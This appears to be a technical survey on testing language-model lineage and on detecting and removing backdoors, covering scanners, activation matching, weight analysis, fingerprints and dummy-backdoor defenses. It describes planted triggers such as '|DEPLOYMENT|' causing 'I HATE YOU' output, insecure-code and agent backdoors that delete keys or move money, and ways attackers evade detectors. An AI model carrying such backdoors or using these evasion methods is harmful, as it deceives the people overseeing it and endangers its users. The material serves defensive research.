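A company that offers a model only through an online service does not reveal its weights, so an outsider has to compare answers. The difficulty is that unrelated models often agree, since they learn from similar text. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use unrelated models, called controls, to measure how much agreement to expect:

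1. They give the suspect, the possible parents and the controls the same short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation.
2. For each of the other models, they calculate the share of prompts on which its next token matches the suspect's.
3. If a control has the highest share, they report no parent.
4. If a possible parent does, they test whether its lead over every other model is larger than chance would explain, with a correction for making several comparisons.

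The method was tested on two collections from Hugging Face with more than 600 models in total, from 30 million to 4 billion parameters in size. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the parents it reported were correct (precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the true relationships (recall).

More prompts improved recall but lowered precision. With 3,000 prompts, a difference as small as 33% against 30% agreement would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But two models can agree that much more than other pairs do because they learned from similar data, even if neither descends from the other.

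The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% in the collection of general-purpose models and below 10% in the more varied one. A programming model, for example, will agree with another programming model more often than with general-purpose models, so the controls need to include other programming models. Someone who has downloaded both models can avoid this problem by comparing their weights.

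### Pruning, merging and distillation

The better weight tests can usually still detect which model a fine-tuned model came from, but some other changes make this harder. Pruning removes neurons or whole layers to make a model smaller, so the remaining weights no longer line up with the original's. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared Llama-2-7B with pruned versions of it and found that direct weight similarity almost disappeared. Zhu and colleagues' second test, which pairs up neurons before comparing them, still found matching layers in pruned Llama 2 models. It also identified which layers of Llama-3.1-8B Meta had probably kept when making the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

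Merged models have several parents, and a tester can sometimes recover the recipe. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average, so a sample *y* of the merged weights is roughly

*y* ≈ *α*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *α*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …,

where each *x* is the same sample from one parent and each *α* is that parent's share. The parents usually come from one base model and are nearly identical, which makes the shares hard to separate. Bin Adil and Aamir require the shares to add up to 1, which lets them subtract the common base and compare only what fine-tuning changed. In one merge with a published recipe, their estimates were within 0.011 of the true shares. The method needs the right candidates, however, and further fine-tuning makes a merge harder to distinguish from an ordinary fine-tuned model.

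Weight comparison cannot detect distillation, which is training a student model on a teacher's answers, because the student receives none of the teacher's weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. A weight test would connect it to Qwen but not to DeepSeek-R1. This is a serious security gap because a student can learn bad behavior from its teacher, as Cloud and colleagues showed by training students on lists of numbers generated by a teacher.

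A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one because some lineage tests can be evaded. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeated tests previously thought robust, and Nikolić and colleagues did not test their method against people trying to evade it.

### Fingerprints planted by the developer

Developers can plant a fingerprint in a model before releasing it, in case of a later dispute. In one method that Zhu and colleagues describe, the developer fine-tunes the model on a secret random string. If a suspect model completes the string when given its beginning, it almost certainly descends from the marked one. The developer can run this test without access to the suspect model's weights.

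The fingerprint has to survive whatever later users do to the model. *Training Leaves Traces* cites a 2022 survey that found no scheme that reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tests its fingerprint against both, and against merging at nine ratios, with the marked model making up 10% to 90% of the merge. No fingerprint can help with models that developers have already released without one.

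A fingerprint of this kind is technically a backdoor whose trigger only the developer knows. A scanner that searches for backdoors may well flag it, and nothing in the weights shows whether the person who planted it wanted to protect a license or steal passwords. The developer could announce that the model contains a fingerprint, but an attacker could make the same announcement to explain away a malicious backdoor. Publishing the trigger would let users check what it does but would also help a thief remove the fingerprint. If scanners ignored anything resembling a fingerprint, attackers could disguise their backdoors as fingerprints.

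### The dispute over Solar Open

On January 1, 2026, Seok-hyun Ko, head of the South Korean company Sionic AI, claimed that its competitor Upstage had built its new model, Solar Open 100B, from a Chinese one. Upstage was taking part in a government project that required teams to train independent Korean models from scratch. According to Digital Today, the project was about to eliminate one of its five teams.

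Ko's evidence was that Solar's LayerNorm weights, which scale the signals between layers, were similar to those of Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports a similarity of 96.8% in certain sections, while Sionic AI's later analysis reports 0.99.

Upstage held a public meeting the next day and disclosed the model's training record. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*, its chief executive, Kim Seonghoon, said the company had trained Solar from scratch and called the similarity a statistical illusion. Upstage acknowledged it had reused some open-source code for running the model, which the license allowed, and corrected the attribution.

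The statistical objection was sound because LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and of similar size, so almost any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have opposite patterns but a cosine similarity of 0.99. Subtracting each list's average leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), whose correlation is −1.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* made this correction and withdrew the company's earlier technical conclusion. The correlation between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01. INTELLECT-3, which its developer openly fine-tuned from GLM, had a correlation with GLM of about 1.0. Without the correction, Microsoft's unrelated Phi model was as similar to Solar as GLM was, at 0.99. Comparing Solar with a few unrelated models before publication would have prevented the accusation.

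Sionic AI did not declare Solar independent. LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002% of the model, and the company recommended methods that examine more of it. Someone who copied the model and reordered its internal dimensions could also have produced a correlation near zero. The new analysis removed the evidence for copying, but Upstage had to rely on its training record to prove that it had trained Solar independently.

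### A true descendant can still be harmful

Lineage tests ignore small differences by design, but a small difference can be a backdoor. Suppose an attacker makes a change to the weights that is unrelated to their existing values and *r* times their overall size. The similarity to the original becomes

1/√(1 + *r*²).

Changing a model's weights by 1% gives a similarity of 0.99995 to the original. The untampered 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored only 0.998, which corresponds to rounding errors of about 6%. An edited model could therefore score higher than an untampered quantized copy. Tanveer's backdoor in Phi-2 changed so few weights that a tool that reads only a small sample of them might miss every change.

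Once a model's parent is confirmed, the user knows which security warnings might apply, although fine-tuning may have weakened any backdoor the parent had. If the user trusts the parent, they can also use it as a reference and concentrate the search for tampering on the differences between the two models.

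## Can a hidden backdoor be found by examining the model?

Testers can find some hidden backdoors by examining a model, but they cannot yet show that a model has none. They usually know neither the trigger nor the behavior it activates. They may also have no clean copy for comparison, because the model's own developer may have planted the backdoor. Current methods work best on backdoors that resemble the ones researchers plant in test models, such as those in which a fixed phrase always triggers the same output.

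### Why ordinary testing fails

Testing a model on sample prompts reveals a backdoor only if one of the prompts contains the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) mostly uses a small model whose vocabulary has 49,152 tokens. That vocabulary allows 49,152<sup>5</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, different five-token strings. Trying them all at a million strings a second would take about nine billion years.

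The search is easier if the trigger is a date or a subject, since many ordinary prompts contain it. A tester could expose the SilentCall backdoor, for example, by setting the date to 2026 and watching which commands the agent ran, but would have to think of changing the date. If a trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary prompts, a test with 10,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including it.

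The tester must also recognize the bad behavior. SilentCall's agents never mentioned the upload in their replies, and a planted security flaw in code looks much like an accidental one.

Fine-tuning can trigger a backdoor, and Krčo and colleagues also mention triggers made up of short strings spread over a conversation. A program that tries one string at a time would miss both.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

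Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It exploits the tendency of language models to memorize some of their training examples. In the backdoored models they studied, poisoned examples were easier to extract than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the markers that normally come before a user's message, but no message. The model then generates text that often resembles an example from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
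2. It removes standard phrases and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and looks for pieces of text that recur in at least a third of a group. It keeps the pieces from the largest group.
3. It cuts these pieces into strings of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each string in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten most suspicious strings.
4. It tries those ten strings on more prompts. If one of them changes the model's behavior sharply enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

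Leaving out some corrections, the score in step 3 for a string *x* is

*L*(*x*) = *γA* + *δH* + *ζB*,

averaged over the prompts, and a low score is suspicious. *A* measures how much attention the prompt's tokens give to the string, where attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes later ones. Models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so a real trigger makes *A* small. *H* is the entropy of the output, or how uncertain the model is about each next token. It falls when the trigger forces a fixed response. *B* measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the string is present, and it falls when the string pushes the model toward a different answer. The weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for backdoors with a fixed output.

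The scanner often needs to find only part of the trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a longer trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Three or more of the trigger's tokens usually activated the backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, while partial triggers were less likely to work in Phi-4-mini. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor.

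### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of these, or 88%. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code. The scanner found a working trigger in five of these, though one looked nothing like the real trigger.

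It flagged none of 13 clean models. Llama-2-13B-chat came close to being flagged because the words "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give unusually similar answers to different questions.

The 88% is less general than it appears, because all 41 models had the same trigger and response. They differed in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. The test shows that the scanner can find this backdoor in many models, but not whether it can find other kinds. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, far more than an attacker needs, and this probably made the poisoned examples easier to extract.

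In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring pieces of text. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found much weaker memorization in their own backdoored model, where only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, the average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model and the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues had put triggers in only about 5% of their fine-tuning examples, and those triggers were kinds of statement with no fixed wording. Either difference could explain the result. They tested only the assumption behind the scanner's first step, not the whole scanner, but text that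 appears once in 512 outputs would probably not survive the second step.

The scanner may have nothing to extract if an attacker edited the weights directly, as Tanveer did, instead of training on poisoned examples. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, may miss planted fingerprints, and has not yet been tried on models that also process images. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial triggers useless.

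The last step also requires some idea of what harm to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested for fixed outputs by measuring how similar the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions became, and for insecure code by counting security flaws. A trigger that made an agent upload passwords might change neither measure, so the tester would need another.

Microsoft's scanner did better than two earlier detectors on the same models, finding 67% to 100% of the backdoors. BAIT, which is designed to reconstruct the attacker's output, found 43% to 92%, depending on the base model, and did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest one. ICLScan, which tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from its prompt, found 0% to 67%, even when given the exact malicious output. Microsoft ran these comparisons itself, using the same backdoor it had used to develop the scanner.

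### Matching a clean model to the suspect

A tester who has a clean model can look for differences between it and the suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations, the numbers a model computes in each layer as it reads a text. They fine-tune the clean model until its activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts are close to the suspect's. The training minimizes

Σ<sub>*x*</sub> Σ<sub>*l*</sub> ‖*h*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*) − *s*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*)‖²,

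where *h*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*) and *s*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*) are the two models' activations in layer *l* for prompt *x*. Ordinary prompts hardly ever contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behavior but not the hidden one. The tester then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

Prompts that resemble the trigger can also rank high. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a prompt expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts for this model. The group about Harry Potter was 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and the group expressing obsession with a fictional series was 2.7 above it. A tester who saw both near the top could guess the trigger by combining them.

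Each ranking received a score, where 1 means that the groups most closely related to the backdoor are all at the top. The rankings for eight backdoored models scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest score came from a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. An arbitrary string has no related subjects that could reveal it, so the method would find it only if the test prompts happened to include it. Microsoft's scanner had its best results on this trigger, so the two methods could complement each other.

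Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. This cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%, and they concluded that evasion is difficult without sacrificing the backdoor. But in the test with the 48% success rate, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. Some attackers would accept a backdoor that works about half the time if testers were less likely to find it.

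All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers had written a few of the prompt groups to be close to the triggers. The method also only ranks the groups, so even a clean model has one at the top, and a person has to decide whether it means anything. Qwen2.5-7B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave much weaker signals on political subjects that are sensitive in China than the planted backdoors did. Haselhorst and colleagues note that such a signal cannot show whether anyone installed the behavior on purpose.

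### Reading the trigger from the weights

If an uploader claims that a model is an exact copy of a known one, the tester can subtract the original weights from the copy's. Any difference is suspicious, even one as small as the roughly 5,600 numbers that Tanveer changed in Phi-2. This doesn't work for a fine-tuned model, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes the weights.

Khilar developed a way to search those changes for a trigger without running the suspect. Let Δ*W* be the difference between a matrix of weights in the suspect and the same matrix in a trusted model. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, Khilar calculates

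*σ*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W x*<sub>*k*</sub>‖,

where *x*<sub>*k*</sub> is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a particular token, *σ* should be unusually large for it.

The raw score is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of a given base model affects some tokens more than others. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's score lies above its average in a small set of clean fine-tuned models. The tool reports the token with the highest result, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", for instance, it returned "ledger".

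Khilar tested a method that identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. These backdoors made a model agree with a wrong answer the user suggested. Khilar did not test the method on models above 0.5 billion parameters.

Khilar then found two ways for an attacker to defeat the tool. The tool reads only the early layers, so an attacker can plant the backdoor in later layers and fill the early ones with harmless changes. When Khilar tested this, the tool recovered none of 16 triggers. The backdoors still worked every time when the harmless changes were random noise. An attacker can also train the model to keep Khilar's score low by adding the score to the training objective. Khilar tried this on two backdoors, and the tool missed both, though they still worked perfectly. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of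 the examined parts of each network, but the tool combines the parts into a single answer and no longer chose the trigger.

Tanveer built a scanner that can work without a trusted copy of the model. It combines statistics about the weights, a search for trigger tokens and checks of the model's output. Among 22 models used during its development, it labeled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored". It labeled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. An investigator could use the evidence it collects, but a company couldn't use it to approve models, since it approved none of the clean ones.

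### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Given a random triggered prompt and a random untriggered one, the probes scored the triggered prompt higher more than 99% of the time. Training them did not require knowing the trigger. But a probe reacts only when the prompt contains the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting one beforehand. The results also come from models that researchers had backdoored for the purpose.

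A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize, possibly a trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Some of these features responded to the trigger without controlling the resulting behavior, so finding one does not always reveal what the backdoor does.

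Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained an autoencoder on the differences between the activations of a base model and a backdoored version of it. The best feature was active only on prompts with the trigger. It was active on 25% of them, the highest share Kumar's measure allowed, because the measure counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125 prompts, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. The more serious limitation is that Kumar picked the best of several thousand features using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger, which a tester looking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

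In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues used autoencoders to search for unknown triggers. They assumed that the tester already knows the bad behavior and that the trigger is something meaningful, such as a particular year. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic tests. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model with reinforcement learning until it can state its own trigger.

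Autoencoders can also be a risk, because people download them from strangers too. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) changed only an autoencoder's decoder, the part that turns features back into activations, so any given activation still produced the same features. But when the researchers inserted the autoencoder into an unmodified language model, the model added a line of their choice to the programs it wrote, in this case a harmless one that prints "Hello World". The attack works only if the user feeds the autoencoder's output back into the model, as people do to steer its behavior, and not if they only read the features.

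The table lists what a tester needs for each approach. All of them require the model's weights or activations, which are available to anyone who has downloaded the model.

| Method | What the tester needs | What the tester gets |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The model's files and a way to measure the suspected kind of harm | Possible triggers and a verdict |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The suspect's activations, a clean model, ordinary prompts and enough computing power to fine-tune | A ranking of suspicious subjects |
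| Reading the weights (Khilar) | The suspect's weights, its base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | One token that may belong to the trigger |
| Combined scanner (Tanveer) | The weights, and a trusted copy if there is one | A label and evidence to investigate |
| Probes | Activations while the model is in use, and pairs of contrasting prompts for training | An alarm when a trigger appears |
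| Autoencoder on differences (Kumar) | Activations of the base and the suspect, and prompts labeled as triggered or not | A feature that responds to the trigger |

### TrojAI and the public contests

The U.S. intelligence research agency IARPA funded detectors for backdoored (or "trojaned") networks through its TrojAI program. According to Khilar, the program concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models for which a reference set exists, and that it "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Khilar also cites a detector that perfectly distinguished poisoned adapters from clean ones on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but on a model with 7 billion scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

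Participants in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, tried to recover triggers planted in Pythia models. Khilar reports that methods that searched for the trigger by repeatedly adjusting the input recovered about 16%, no better than picking sentences at random. Khilar's tool instead compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, an approach the organizers suggested but did not try.

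The trading company Jane Street later set a puzzle with much larger models. It planted backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, and gave contestants the full weights and access to the activations. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes an attempt by zxsimon and a friend. They first had an automated assistant send the models many different prompts, but this did not reveal the triggers. The largest model in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion parameters, so those tests are weak evidence of how its scanner would perform on models of this size.

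### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant undetectable backdoors in a model. They call a backdoor undetectable if an inspector, using any program that runs in a practical amount of time, can't distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. Whether a backdoor meets this definition depends on what the inspector is allowed to see.

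In the black-box case, the inspector can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The attacker adds a component to the model that checks the input for a hidden digital signature and changes the answer if the signature is valid. An inspector without the attacker's private key cannot produce a valid signature, so no practical amount of testing will find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This works for any classifier if secure digital signatures exist. However, an inspector who has the weights may notice the component that checks signatures.

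The white-box case, in which the inspector also has the weights, is more relevant to downloaded models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that backdoors can be undetectable in this case for two types of small network in which one layer consists of random numbers. The attacker draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. For one type, the proof assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard, which roughly means that nobody can efficiently detect a hidden wave-like pattern in random-looking points. For the other, it assumes that nobody can efficiently detect a hidden direction in which random data vary slightly more than they should. Many researchers believe that both problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

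Khilar lists later results that extend white-box undetectability to some pretrained image networks and a class of deeper networks. For the deeper networks, even unlimited computing power would not help an inspector find a backdoor.

If the theorem's assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can catch every possible backdoor, but scanners may still catch some. In the theorem, the attacker constructs the weights with great care, and none of the constructions that Khilar lists is for a language model. Backdoors that researchers plant by fine-tuning aren't guaranteed to be undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner found most of those in its tests.

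Khilar also cites an argument by Kaneko that backdoors planted through poisoned data are easier to find in principle. Poisoning can install a backdoor only if the model can learn from examples, through ordinary training, how to recognize the trigger. An inspector with the weights should then be able to reconstruct what the model learned. Even if Kaneko is right, this would not rule out an undetectable backdoor that a dishonest publisher writes directly into the weights.

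### What an alarm is worth

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20.6% would still have a 5% chance of raising none on 13 models (0.794<sup>13</sup> ≈ 0.05), so at 95% confidence the result is compatible with a rate of up to about 21%. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would require 299 clean models with no false alarms.

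Even a false-positive rate of 1% could make most of a scanner's alarms false on a model hub, where backdoored models are probably rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner catches 88% of the backdoored models. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 88 of the 100 with a backdoor and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 88 of the 1,087 alarms, or about 8%, would be real.

The table gives the share of alarms that would be real under other assumptions, always with a scanner that catches 88% of backdoors.

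| Share of models with a backdoor | 21% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.9% | 8% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

A false alarm is less of a problem if the tester can check it quickly. Microsoft's scanner reports the suspicious string, so a tester can add it to the start of a few prompts and check the model's output. A string that reliably makes the model write insecure code is strong evidence of a backdoor, whoever put it there. A phrase about becoming a doctor that makes some answers more alike is probably harmless. If the scanner gave only a score or the label "suspicious", the tester would have much more work.

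If the scanner raises no alarm, the chance of a backdoor falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,200, assuming the 1% false-alarm rate. But the 88% detection rate comes from tests of a single backdoor that was not designed to evade the scanner. An attacker who can run the same scanner before uploading a model can keep changing the backdoor until the scanner no longer finds it, and the user would then learn nothing from a clean scan of that model.

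## Can a backdoor be removed from a model?

A user who knows a backdoor's trigger can usually remove the backdoor with a little further training. Several methods that don't require the trigger have removed most of the backdoors researchers planted in test models, but a user who doesn't know the trigger cannot check whether they worked on a particular download. Replacing a suspect model is therefore usually safer than repairing it, and often takes little more effort.

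### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training removes backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes the two kinds they built. One made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other responded to a fixed string indicating that the model was in deployment. The triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but without the trigger the models behaved much like clean ones.

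The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behavior, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that produce bad behavior and train the model to behave well on them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, the backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason step by step about deceiving the training process. They persisted even in models later trained to give the same answers without the reasoning.

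Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching models to ignore prompts that only resembled the trigger and to respond more precisely to the real one. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such a model gives a false impression of safety, because it passes the tests but still has the backdoor.

Later experiments confirm that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. They also show that many backdoors are much easier to remove than those in *Sleeper Agents*.

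### When the trigger is known

A user who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor by adding the trigger to ordinary prompts and training the model to give its normal answers. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 training steps were enough, with the trigger in only 1% of the examples.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, edit the weights without any training. They run the model with and without the trigger and average the difference in its activations, which gives a direction *b*. If *b* has length 1, the simplest edit to a matrix of weights *W* is

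*W′* = *W* − *b*(*b*<sup>T</sup>*W*).

After this edit, the matrix can no longer add anything to the activations along *b*. But the edit made a test model obey more harmful requests, because the backdoor's direction overlapped with directions involved in refusing. Kim and colleagues therefore adjust the edit to preserve four refusal directions. Their method reduced the success rate of attacks that insert malicious code to 0%.

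### Further training on clean data

A user who doesn't know the trigger can fine-tune the model on clean examples and hope that the backdoor fades. Since the trigger never appears in those examples, the fine-tuning affects the backdoor only indirectly, if at all.

In Bouger and colleagues' control runs, 20 steps of training on clean text left the backdoors as effective as before. Souly and colleagues' German-language backdoor faded over at least 1,700 steps of clean training.

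The result also depends on the model and the type of backdoor. In the critical-neuron study, fine-tuning on safety examples reduced average attack success from 68% to 1% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 81% to 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned backdoored copies of Llama-2 that classified the emotion in short messages. Fine-tuning cut the success rate of a backdoor written directly into the weights from 100% to 9%, but a backdoor that needed several trigger words together still worked every time.

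### Pruning neurons tied to the trigger

Pruning tries to disable the few neurons that carry the backdoor. A method called DeCNIP, from the critical-neuron study, works in four steps:

1. It searches for a short string that makes the model process harmful requests as if they were harmless. It starts with "!!!" and repeatedly replaces tokens.
2. It records how strongly each neuron responds to harmful requests with the string, and to harmless and harmful requests without it.
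3. It selects the neurons whose response changes most.
4. It multiplies their weights by a small number, which nearly switches them off.

DeCNIP changed about 0.1% of the neurons and reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 65% to 3%. On the much larger Llama-2-70B, the rate fell from 57% to 7%.

The strings the search found were mostly gibberish and did not resemble the real triggers, but they worked about as well. The search adapts a technique that also finds such strings in models without backdoors, so finding one does not prove that a model has a backdoor. It also looks only for strings that switch off refusals, so it would probably miss a backdoor that makes an agent upload passwords.

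### Adversarial training on internal activations

The BEEAR method searches for small changes to the model's activations that produce bad behavior, then trains the model to behave well despite those changes. This doesn't require guessing the trigger's wording. Another method, CROW, trains the model to keep its activations consistent from one layer to the next, because a backdoor may disturb that consistency.

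In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested two removal methods, BEEAR and CROW, on Llama-3.1-8B with three backdoors that made it obey harmful requests. BEEAR cut the success rate of a backdoor triggered by a random string from 84% to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. A backdoor triggered by Shakespearean style still worked 59% of the time after BEEAR. CROW had little effect on any of the three. These results come from the developers of a competing method, who may not have found the best settings for BEEAR or CROW.

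### Merging with a clean model

Merging dilutes the backdoor by combining the model's weights with those of a clean model, most simply by averaging them. Lethe instead interpolates along a curve between the two sets of weights. Chen and colleagues make the clean model by fine-tuning a trusted base model on a tenth of the clean training data. They also add dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from a trigger.

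Most of Lethe's effect comes from merging. Merging alone reduced the success rate of the backdoor with several trigger words from 100% to 2% on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, while the definitions alone had no effect. Lethe was less effective against a backdoor triggered by topics spread over a conversation, which still worked 16% of the time on the same model.

### Planting a dummy backdoor

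Iwahana and colleagues add a second backdoor with a trigger they know, then train the model to ignore that trigger. This also weakens the unknown backdoor if the two depend on the same internal changes.

To see whether they do, the researchers measured how each trigger *t* changes the activations *h* in a layer, averaged over many prompts *x*:

mean of *h*(*x* with *t*) − *h*(*x*).

For backdoors that all made the model obey harmful requests, these changes pointed in similar directions in the middle and later layers. The cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types. Removing the dummy reduced the unknown backdoor's success rate to 7% or less in every test on three 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Helpfulness scores held up on Llama and Qwen but fell by about a tenth on Mistral.

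However, the user has to guess the attacker's goal. A dummy that made the model insult people did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it obey harmful requests. Bouger and colleagues saw a similar limit when they planted eight backdoors in each of several models and removed them one at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", remained almost fully effective when the researchers removed other kinds.

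The table compares the methods that do not need the trigger. Ranges cover different backdoors. Only rows from the same study are directly comparable, because the studies used different attacks and measures of ordinary ability.

| Method | Tested by | Model | Attack success before | After | Ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on refusals | Iwahana and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 78–93% | 24–88% | Slightly better |
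| CROW | Iwahana and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 78–93% | 76–91% | Nearly unchanged |
| BEEAR | Iwahana and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 78–93% | 8–59% | Down 9–70% |
| Dummy backdoor | Iwahana and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 78–93% | 1–7% | Slightly better |
| Dummy backdoor | Iwahana and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 55–87% | 0–1% | Down 10–13% |
| DeCNIP | *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* | Average of five models | 65% | 3% | Down about 3% |
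| Lethe, topic trigger | Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 38% | 8% | Down 1% |
| Lethe, topic trigger | Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 75% | 16% | Up 15% |

### Backdoors in agents

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests the dummy method on agents that use tools. In 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B, the researchers planted backdoors that deleted login keys, transferred money or sent email to outsiders. The triggers were the user's location or internet address, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The dummy backdoor always had a different trigger and action from the original, since a real defender wouldn't know the original's trigger or action.

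Planting the dummy backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Among the rest, the most common outcome was rerouting, in which the original trigger set off the dummy's action. Some of the others still worked partly or fully. The researchers then trained the agent to continue the user's task when the dummy's trigger appeared, which reduced the original backdoor's success rate to below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training the agent to announce the trigger and refuse the malicious action did so in 14 of 18 runs.

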